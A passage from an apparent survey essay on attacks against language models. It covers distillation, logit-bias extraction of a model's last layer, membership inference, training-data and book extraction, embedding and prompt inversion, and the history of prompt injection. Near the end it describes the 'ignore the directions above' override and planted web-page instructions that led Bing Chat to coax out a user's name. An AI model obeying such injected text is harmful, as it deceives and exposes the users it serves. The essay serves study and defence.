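Carlini and colleagues distinguish two standards for a copy. Fidelity means giving the same output as the target on every input, mistakes included. Accuracy means performing as well as the target on some kind of task. A distiller wants accuracy, often on only a few tasks. A distiller would therefore count a copy that outperformed its target as a success, though it would be a poor extraction by the measures of 2016 because it disagreed with the target too often.

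Some distillers may use a model to produce training material without trying to copy the model itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, write politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers, as a reward model would. In both cases, the finished model might behave quite unlike Claude.

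| Part | Extraction before 2020 | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Queries, preferably answered with probabilities | Queries answered with text |
| Timing | After the target's training | After the target's training |
| Property violated | Confidentiality of the model | The provider's limits on use, and confidentiality where the provider hides some of the output |
| Flaw | Precise numerical answers pin down the parameters | Good answers make good training data |
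| Remedy | Return labels without probabilities | Identity checks, detection across accounts, degraded answers for suspects |

The access and timing categories survive, and so does the goal if defined loosely as getting a cheap substitute for an expensive model. The flaw is different because a provider can stop returning probabilities and still have a useful product, but it can't stop returning good answers.

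### One recovered layer

Parameter recovery succeeded once against commercial language models, for a small part of each. Carlini and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, attacked the last layer, which multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix *W* to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. For example, LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens and an *h* of 4,096.

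The scores for any prompt therefore have far fewer degrees of freedom than there are scores. If *h* were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, an attacker who had seen the scores for two prompts could write the five scores for any third prompt as a weighted sum of those two lists. So the attacker sends random prompts until a new list of scores is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The number of earlier lists is *h*, the width of the model. The same scores also reveal *W*, up to an *h*-by-*h* transformation that the attacker can't determine.

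Providers did not hand out full lists of scores. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the output. Carlini and colleagues combined the two. They added a large bias *B* to four tokens, which pushed all four into the top five beside the model's own first choice, *R*. For each of the four tokens, *i*, they could then calculate

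$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

where *y* is a log-probability that the service returned and *z* is the hidden score. By working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time, they recovered every score relative to *R*.

With OpenAI's permission, the team extracted the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. Finding the width of one version of GPT-3.5 cost about $200. The team estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost $2,000 but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the team not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

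This is parameter extraction as it was understood in 2016, and it exploits the same flaw, a service that returns precise numbers. But it recovers very little of a model. The last layer holds about 131 million parameters in LLaMA 7B, or 2% of the total, and about 0.4% of the total in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than that layer and no immediate practical use for it. They left open whether attacks like theirs pose more danger to developers than distillation already does.

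OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several such changes, including refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive, and adding noise to the scores. They also showed that the attack can work without log-probabilities, at a higher cost, if customers can set a bias. As with the remedies of 2016, the provider returns less information.

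### Whether distillation is an attack

Distillation is also an ordinary way to train a model. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" and points out that leading developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Straits Times states that it is not illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. On this view, a distiller who violates these terms has broken a contract, but distillation does not belong in a list of security problems, because the model worked as designed, any single request could have come from an honest customer, and there is no bug to fix.

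Excluding distillation because it uses permitted queries to a model working as designed would also exclude model extraction and membership inference. The attacker of 2016 sent the same kind of queries, and Siva Kumar and colleagues counted model stealing among the attacks that break no technical rules of access. Authorisation also matters much more to security than this argument allows, since a thief who logs in with a stolen password follows the same steps as the owner but has no permission to do so.

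How well this reply works depends on what the distiller did. Some providers hide the step-by-step reasoning their models write before answering, because it makes very good training data. Someone who tricks the model into revealing that text has breached its confidentiality, whether or not they train on it. Using false accounts to get around a ban on a country or company breaches access controls, but it is ordinary fraud and has nothing to do with machine learning. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), however, foreign developers also buy logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. A buyer who accepted no terms and evaded no controls has not attacked the model in any useful sense, so the objection seems right in that case.

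Critics also accuse American companies of a double standard, because they trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles. Tom's Hardware also reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to generate early training data. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so Thinking Machines had no barrier to get around. The complaint about books is stronger, but it concerns fairness and copyright, and American companies could still be victims of fraud even if they are hypocritical.

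### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic extended the accusation to seven companies in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026). The table gives Anthropic's counts, with the later ones taken from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

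| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

Anthropic alleges that the operators of the Alibaba campaign added the same instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and that Alibaba trained its Qwen models on the results. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), another Reuters report, gives a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If about that many accounts were active at the peak, each sent an average of one request roughly every 100 seconds over the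 full day.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and used the replies as training data, and that Moonshot's customers believed Kimi was answering them. If so, the customers were victims too, because some of their conversations contained sensitive information.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader charge in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies judge distillation to be the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

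Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, request metadata, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. In one campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

The dates in the agencies' account also conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later revisions of V3, but then the stated period is wrong. For Moonshot, the agencies list GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. Neither slip disproves the main charge, but both suggest that somebody compiled the lists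 carelessly.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. ITPro reports that the ministry also said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Moonshot denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

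Reuters found partial confirmation independent of the accusers. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that researchers at universities and companies, including Alibaba, openly described how they trained on the output of American models. These documents confirm the practice but provide little evidence about false accounts or stolen reasoning, which researchers would be unlikely to disclose in a paper.

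How much distillation contributed to Chinese progress is much less certain. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. The quantities support the second view, at least for pretraining. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.1% of the 11 trillion that Vassilev and colleagues give as suitable for a very large model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would mostly slow the updates developers make between flagship releases by training existing models further. He expected limits on computing power to matter more for the next generation of models.

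### Policy up to December 2026

The American government has threatened penalties for distillation more readily than it has imposed them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) had reported that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to that list, apparently for other reasons, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the administration had listed nobody over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the federal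 government to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

The measure that did take effect restricts computing power. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has covered some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. In guidance issued on 1 December, the department gave some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue. Anthropic argued in February that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips, so such a rule might reduce distillation indirectly. Moonshot, which relies heavily on overseas data centres, stands to lose more from the rule than developers that train partly on Chinese hardware.

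Most direct action against distillation falls to the providers. The three agencies advise them to watch for accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum usage at once, and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer would then pay for worse answers with no way of knowing. In October, according to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which limits one way of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. None of these steps would stop a developer from buying logs of other people's conversations.

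### Model theft in the frameworks

OWASP's 2023 entry for model theft covered both breaking in to steal the weights and copying a model by querying it. In 2025 OWASP dropped the entry and moved copying by query into the entry for unbounded consumption. Weight theft has had no obvious place in the list since then, which is defensible because it is conventional theft of a valuable file.

The new category only partly fits distillation. Campaigns of millions of requests do show up as heavy consumption, and distillers who share flat-rate subscriptions among many people may well cost the provider more than they pay. But providers complain that distillation helps their rivals, and it would help them just as much if the distillers paid full price for every token. Recovering a model's last layer fits the category even less well. For ada, this cost Carlini and colleagues 4 dollars, which no spending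 limit would catch, but a limit on requests might have caught it because it took up to 20 million queries.

The generative half of the NIST index has no identifier for model extraction or distillation attacks. ATLAS has a technique for extracting a model through its query interface, and the three agencies mapped the Chinese campaigns to ATLAS. Help Net Security lists the methods that the mapping could not cover: resold access that hides the customer's country, pools of premium accounts, and software that reroutes requests when a provider blocks one path. These methods all evade account controls, so the gaps in ATLAS here are mostly unrelated to machine learning.

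The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced on 22 October, would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill went to the House science committee. Every large developer uses the same technique in ordinary training, so the definition would have to depend on whether the developer had permission or how it accessed the model.

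## Model inversion, membership inference and memorised training data

Vassilev and colleagues omit model extraction from the generative half of the NIST index but list data extraction and prompt extraction, in which the attacker gets text out of a system instead of copying the model. Data extraction depends on regurgitation, in which a generative model outputs passages it memorised in training.

Before 2020, researchers had defined model inversion, membership inference and unintended memorisation separately. Regurgitation fits the definition of memorisation much better than that of inversion, though it can look like a newer name for inversion because both give an attacker something resembling the training data.

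### Inversion of a dosing formula and a face recogniser

The term "model inversion" comes from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), a study of the blood thinner warfarin. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes. Medical researchers had published a formula that predicts it from genotype, age, height and other details. In the attack Fredrikson and colleagues studied, someone who has the formula and knows a patient's actual dose and some background facts tries to infer the patient's genotype. They defined inversion as using a model trained to predict one variable to infer the sensitive attributes it takes as inputs.

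The attacker tries each possible genotype in turn, completes the patient's record with it, and runs the record through the model:

$$\hat{x}_1 = \arg\max_{v} \; \mathrm{err}\big(y, f(v, x_2, \dots, x_t)\big) \cdot \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

Here *f* is the model, *y* is the patient's real dose, *v* is the genotype being tested (replacing *x*<sub>1</sub>), and *x*<sub>2</sub> to *x*<sub>t</sub> are the facts the attacker knows. The term err is the probability of the gap between the model's prediction for *v* and the real dose, and each *p*<sub>i</sub> is how common a value is in the population. As an invented example, suppose the model predicts weekly doses of 42, 33 and 24 mg for the three variants. If the patient takes 25 mg, the attacker picks the third variant unless it is very rare.

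The team derived the model from data on 2,644 patients. The attack predicted one of the genes correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% without the model. A model trained directly to predict that gene was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack.

The attack was only about four percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so most of what the attacker learned was about warfarin and genes in general. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, objected to calling this a privacy breach by the model. Once a study shows that a gene affects the dose, the finding also applies to people who weren't in it, and the model's creator can't protect them without making the model less useful. In the warfarin study, for example, differential privacy strong enough to stop the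 attack also distorted the doses, and in simulated clinical trials it raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under ordinary practice.

The objection applies less well to the follow-up by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), because the models they attacked leaked something about the people who had answered the surveys used for training. These were decision trees (models that sort people by a series of questions) trained on lifestyle surveys and available on BigML. The 2014 method did badly on them, and would have wrongly concluded almost 60% of the time that a respondent had watched pornography in the past year. BigML also published how many training records had followed each path through a tree, and an attack that used these counts produced no false positives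 on two trees. That result held only for people known to be in the training data, and precision was much worse for everyone else.

The same paper presents the attack on face recognition that reconstructed a person's face from their name. With about 10,300 pixels per image, there are too many possible images to try them all, so the attacker adjusts one image step by step in whatever direction raises the model's confidence that it shows the named person. The resulting image can closely resemble the person without matching any training photograph, and Shokri and colleagues stressed that inversion "does not produce an actual member of the model's training dataset".

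### Membership inference and shadow models

In membership inference, the attacker already has the complete record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. Shokri and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only send inputs to a classifier and read the probabilities it returns. Models often give more confident answers on records they trained on, but the attacker doesn't know how much more confident, because they have never seen the training data.

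The team solved this by training "shadow models" that imitate the target. The attacker gathers or invents data like the target's and trains several models on parts of it, perhaps on the same commercial service. The attacker then labels each model's outputs "in" or "out", according to whether the record was in that model's training data, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. To test a record, the attacker sends it to the target and gives the output to this classifier.

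For models trained on 10,000 retail transaction records, the membership inference attack had a median accuracy of 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half the test records came from the training data. The attack was more than 70% accurate on hospital discharge records from Texas.

Later researchers found that most of this setup was unnecessary. The survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes how Yeom and colleagues compared the model's loss on a record with its average loss in training. A low loss means that the model gave the correct answer a high probability. According to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), a cut-off of this kind was nearly as accurate as a neural network trained with shadow models.

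### Unintended memorisation and planted test strings

In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues studied models that generate text. They defined unintended memorisation as a trained network's tendency to reveal the presence of training data that is irrelevant to the task and does not improve accuracy, such as someone's social security number.

Researchers trained a small model, with about 600,000 parameters, to predict the next character in 5 megabytes of financial news. The model was much too small to store all of that text. They added one sentence to the training text, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", and stopped training when the model performed best on unseen text. When they typed the sentence up to the first few digits, the model completed the number.

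To measure memorisation, the team needed more than an anecdote. The probability a model gives to a sentence is a poor measure by itself, because a good model of English will prefer "Mary had a little lamb" to "correct horse battery staple" even if it trained only on the latter. So they planted random strings, which they called canaries, and compared each with all the equally plausible strings they could have planted instead. If *R* is the set of possible strings and the canary comes out at a given rank in order of probability, its exposure is:

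$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the model learned nothing about the canary, the canary would typically rank around 500 million, with an exposure of about 1. A canary that ranks first has the maximum exposure, about 29.9. The planted canary, "The random number is 281265017", ranked first. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

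The canaries showed that memorisation began early in training, long before the model reached its best performance, and that common precautions against overfitting did not prevent it. Two versions of one model were almost equally accurate, but the team could extract a canary from one of them after planting it nine times. Differentially private training eliminated the memorisation but made the models somewhat less useful. The researchers also recovered credit card numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron. Google applied their tests to Smart Compose, its feature for completing sentences in email.

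Researchers still use canaries to study how language models memorise data during fine-tuning. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) measures exposure and recovery separately, because a secret that ranks first among the candidates may still not appear in the model's most likely output. Text that isn't a candidate secret could be more probable.

### Why regurgitation descends from memorisation

| | Attacker starts with | Attacker obtains |
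|---|---|---|
| Inversion | The model, plus facts about a person or a class label | An estimate of a hidden attribute, or an image typical of the label |
| Membership inference | The model and a complete record | A yes or no |
| Training-data extraction | The model and a prompt, sometimes an empty one | The record itself |

A warfarin model trains on patient records but outputs a dose, so anyone who wants a patient's details needs an inversion algorithm to infer them from doses. A language model trains on text and outputs text, so it can reproduce a memorised record in full during ordinary use. *The Secret Sharer* raised the possibility that users would find such completions by accident.

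Rounding the confidence scores made the 2015 inversion attacks much less effective, but it would not stop a model from writing out a phone number. To reduce regurgitation, developers limit what the model retains, for example by using differential privacy or removing duplicates from the training data, or they block known passages in its output.

Some researchers define inversion more broadly. *The Secret Revealer* uses the term for any abuse of access to a model to infer information about the training data. Regurgitation then counts as inversion, but so does membership inference, and the term no longer distinguishes attacks that need different defences. A better reason to hesitate before separating extraction from inversion is that extraction sometimes involves a search. Carlini and colleagues described an algorithm that finds a secret even when the model assigns very low probability to parts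 of it, so that ordinary generation would miss it. But that search still recovers an exact string from the training data, whereas inversion produces only a likeness of a face.

### From GPT-2 to whole books

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Carlini, Tramèr and others, established "extraction" as a term for recovering training data. The team generated 600,000 samples from the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Most were ordinary generated text, so the team used membership inference to find the memorised passages. One measure compared the probability GPT-2 gave a sample with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it, because text that is merely repetitive gets a high probability but also compresses well. The team searched the web for 1,800 of the most suspicious samples, and OpenAI helped confirm the matches. They found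 604 memorised passages, some containing names, phone numbers or email addresses. Some passages appeared in only one training document. The true total was probably much higher, because the team never checked the other samples.

Membership inference survived as part of another attack, the extraction of training data from GPT-2. The attacker in 2016 already had a record and tested whether it was in the training data, whereas the GPT-2 attackers generated candidate records from the model.

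Companies then began training their models to behave as assistants, and these models seldom recited training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Nasr, Carlini and others, showed that chat training had mostly hidden the memorisation. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually switched to unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. Since OpenAI had not published that data, the team assembled 9 terabytes of public web text and counted an output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched that text. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. The attack made the model emit training data about 150 times as often as in normal use.

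Copyright lawsuits shifted attention from memorised personal data, such as phone numbers, to memorised books. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), by Cooper, Gokaslan and others, tested more than a dozen models whose weights anyone can download. For passages throughout each book, the team gave a model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing the continuation for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. For Llama 1 65B, released about 17 months earlier, the figure was 4.4%. Even the large models had memorised very little of most books.

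In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and others gave each of four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the team first had to try many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked. They then measured how much of the book each model reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word blocks. For the first Harry Potter novel, the share was 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking, and all four models are now old. The results show that a commercial model with refusal training can memorise nearly all of a novel and reproduce it.

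### What counts as extraction

The four results are not points on one scale, because each team counted something different.

| Work | Attacker supplies | Counts as extracted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2021 | Little or no text | A passage confirmed in the training data | 604 of 1,800 samples checked |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | A request to repeat a word | 50 tokens in a row found in public web text | Over 10,000 passages |
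| Llama 3.1 70B, 2025 | 50 tokens from the book | The next 50 tokens, with at least 50% probability | 42% of one novel |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2026 | The book's opening words | Long blocks that nearly match | 95.8% of one novel |

The danger depends mostly on what the attacker must supply. An attacker who must type 50 tokens from every page already has the book. The 2025 test is good evidence that the text is in the weights, which a copyright court might ask about, but it does not show that an outsider could obtain the text from the model. The 2023 paper called text "discoverable" if it comes out only when the attacker supplies the words before it, and "extractable" if an attacker can get it without having the training data.

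Whether a model appears to have memorised a passage can depend on how its output tokens are chosen. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%. A program that always takes the most likely token will reproduce the passage every time. A program that samples at random, as chat products usually do, will reproduce it with probability 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. To reach the 50% chance that Cooper et al. required, the model has to average about 98.6% per token. If a study reports that a model memorised a passage without stating how tokens were chosen, it could mean that the model reproduced the passage under either method.

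Exact matching also produces both false negatives and false positives. It misses a page that differs from the training text by one word in every 40, though a reader or a judge would call that page a copy. It also counts 50 tokens of a software licence, even though thousands of sites reproduce the licence and nobody would object to its disclosure.

Famous books also fit the 2018 definition of memorisation poorly, because Carlini and colleagues had in mind rare strings that are useless for the task. A famous novel appears on the web many times, in whole and in quotation, and someone might well want a language model to know its first line. The weights retain the text in a similar way, but at least partly because it is repeated, and the harm is to an author's market rather than to someone's privacy. Differential privacy protects individual records, so it gives much less protection to a passage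 that appears in a thousand of them.

### Membership inference on language models

The loss test carries over to language models easily. For a text of *n* tokens, the attacker averages the model's loss per token and declares the text a member if the average falls below some threshold *τ*:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) < \tau$$

In *LLM Security*, a survey of attacks on language models, Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) describe membership inference as a way to identify specific sensitive records, since models retain traces of their training data. However, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and others tested several attacks on Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public, and found that most did barely better than guessing. Some earlier successes seem to have come from comparing old documents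 with new ones, in which case the attacks may have detected only the documents' dates.

Membership inference with a loss threshold fails in large part because a low loss can mean either that the model trained on a text or that the text is easy to predict. Canaries, which are strings inserted into the training data, avoid this problem because the experimenter knows every string that could have been inserted instead and can compare their losses. A real newspaper article has no such list of alternatives.

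Membership inference is harder at the scale of language models. A classifier may train on the same 10,000 records many times, but a language model usually sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so each document leaves a fainter trace. Membership also becomes harder to define. If an article is missing from the training data but forty pages that quote it are present, neither "member" nor "non-member" is quite right.

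A better test compares the target's loss on a text with the losses of other models, some trained on that text and some not. This is the shadow-model idea again, but only a few companies can train dozens of large language models to test one. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), by Hayes, Shumailov and others, ran this test on models of up to a billion parameters. The attacks beat guessing, which contradicts the claim that membership inference cannot work on pretrained language models. But in realistic settings, the probability that a test scored a random member above a random non-member stayed below 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Hayes and colleagues also found no simple relationship between how well membership inference worked and how much text they could extract. The models were small by commercial standards, so how well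 the attacks would work on a leading model remains unknown.

An average score also hides the errors that matter most. Suppose a model was trained on 1,000 of a million documents, and someone tests all million to see which ones it was trained on. The numbers in the table are invented, except that the first test is as accurate as the median attack on Google's service in 2016, with its errors spread evenly.

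| | Members caught | Non-members wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 94% | 6% | 940 | 59,940 | 1.5% |
| Test B | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | about 10 | 83% |

On a sample where half the records are members of the training set, test A is right 94% of the time and test B only 52.5%, barely better than chance. But when members are rare, a publisher who sued over works flagged by test A would be wrong about 98 times in 100, while test B's flags would be worth investigating. Many researchers therefore now report how many members a test catches at a fixed, very low false positive rate. An attack that identifies a few people with near certainty is a serious privacy breach even if it reveals nothing about anyone else.

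### Inversion of embeddings and prompts

The older sense of inversion, in which an attacker works back from an output to a hidden input, survives in attacks on embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrieval systems store to represent the meaning of each passage. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), by Morris, Kuleshov and others, showed that a program can recover text from these lists, which developers sometimes treat as harmless because people can't read them. The program guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the target, corrects the guess, and repeats. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, though longer passages are harder. It also recovered patients' full names from embedded clinical notes.

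This is the warfarin attack with a different model. The attacker has an output, tries candidate inputs, and keeps the one whose output is closest. Unlike regurgitation, the attack does not depend on memorisation, because the embedding model need not have trained on the notes. The attacker needs a copy of the stored numbers and, usually, access to the embedding model. The practical remedy is to protect the numbers as carefully as the documents they came from.

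OWASP's entry for vector and embedding weaknesses covers inversion alongside problems such as users reading passages they have no permission to see, leaks between customers who share an index, and planted documents. Most of these other problems are ordinary access control failures, and only inversion belongs to adversarial machine learning. The entry is new because the software it covers is new. Invicti reports that OWASP left the entry's scope unchanged in 2026.

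Attackers can also reconstruct hidden prompts. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and others used a model's next-token probabilities to reconstruct the preceding text. With Llama 2 7B, they recovered 27% of prompts exactly. Like the attack that recovered a model's last layer, this one relies on detailed numerical output, and a service that returns only text gives the attacker much less information.

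Attackers can often get a model to repeat its system prompt by asking with the right wording. Vassilev and colleagues list this as prompt extraction. As with regurgitated training data, the model outputs the text itself, but the system prompt sits in the context window instead of the parameters, so the developer can remove it by editing a file.

### From system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

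When OWASP renamed system prompt leakage as hidden context exposure in 2026, it also widened the entry to include material such as retrieved policy documents and descriptions of the tools the model can call. According to SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide to the entry, the exposure occurs when an attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs this material. This definition covers both asking the model for its prompt and reconstructing the prompt through inversion. Unlike NIST, which separates attacks by what the attacker does, OWASP classifies them by what is exposed.

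SecureFlag gives three cases, which show that the severity of an exposure can range from trivial to critical. In one, a support chatbot's system prompt states that customers with a certain code go to a premium service, and an attacker who reads the code poses as a premium customer. In another, the developer has put a key to an outside service in the prompt or a tool description, and the attacker uses the key elsewhere. In the third, the attacker learns only the names and parameters of the tools, which is not a breach by itself but helps the attacker choose targets for a later attack.

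OWASP advises assuming that users can discover hidden context and keeping nothing secret in it. By that standard, a leaked system prompt is not in itself a security failure. In the chatbot case, the application failed by letting a code in a prompt decide who gets which service, when ordinary software should have checked the customer's account. SecureFlag refers readers to CWE-200, the long-standing entry for exposing sensitive information to someone who shouldn't have it. That description seems sufficient for the key and the customer code.

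The wider name makes better sense for agents, whose context may hold dozens of tool descriptions written without attackers in mind. Invicti describes the 2026 entry as treating exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, for instance by giving someone who plants instructions in a web page the exact name of the tool to call. The entry also overlaps with others on the list, since a password in a prompt is sensitive information disclosure whichever entry an assessor files it under.

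## Prompt injection and the comparison with code injection

An attacker who has learned a tool's name from an application's hidden context still has to make the application call the tool, usually through prompt injection. In this attack, untrusted text in a model's input overrides the application's instructions. No attack family of 2019 had this name, but some engineers recognised the attack within days as an old software flaw.

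### Discovery and naming in 2022

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted on Twitter the results of asking GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the directions above and answer "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks.

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gave the attack its name the next day. Simon Willison, a software developer, chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, because developers were building GPT-3 products by joining their own instructions to whatever a customer typed. That week, people found a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, hundreds of people tried to hijack the bot before it went offline, and one got it to threaten to overthrow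 the president if he did not support remote work.

The AI safety company Preamble found the flaw before Goodside did. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble reported the problem to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, received an acknowledgement within half an hour, and made the report public on 22 September. Preamble's Jon Cefalu repeated the claim the next day in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022). *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), a guide from the security firm NCC Group, credits Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with making the problem public.

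Preamble had found the flaw while using GPT-3 for classification, and its academic paper describes the attacks as "handcrafted adversarial examples". Researchers usually use that term for inputs that make a model go wrong, so Preamble had in effect treated its discovery as a form of evasion. Willison, who came from web development, treated the same behaviour as a form of injection, and his term became the common one.

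### Indirect prompt injection

In Goodside's examples the attacker typed the text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that the attacker needs no access to the application. They can plant instructions in a web page, an email or a code library for someone else's application to fetch. The paper called this indirect prompt injection.

They built a chat application on GPT-4 with mock tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and saving notes. They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page a user had open in the Edge browser. They put their instructions in HTML comments, which browsers don't display.

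The hidden text contained instructions for Bing Chat to get the user's real name and pass it on, but didn't suggest how. Bing Chat asked a team member posing as a journalist about work, then whether they wrote under a pen name, and later pressed them to follow a link containing the name. In the mock application, an incoming email caused the assistant to send the same malicious text to the user's contacts, making the text a worm. Instructions in code comments also changed the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but much less reliably inside large programs.

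These were demonstrations without reported success rates, so they show that the attack was possible but little about how often it would work. A more telling result is that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it arrived through a web page. Microsoft had evidently filtered what users typed but not text from web pages.

### The line between prompt injection and jailbreaking

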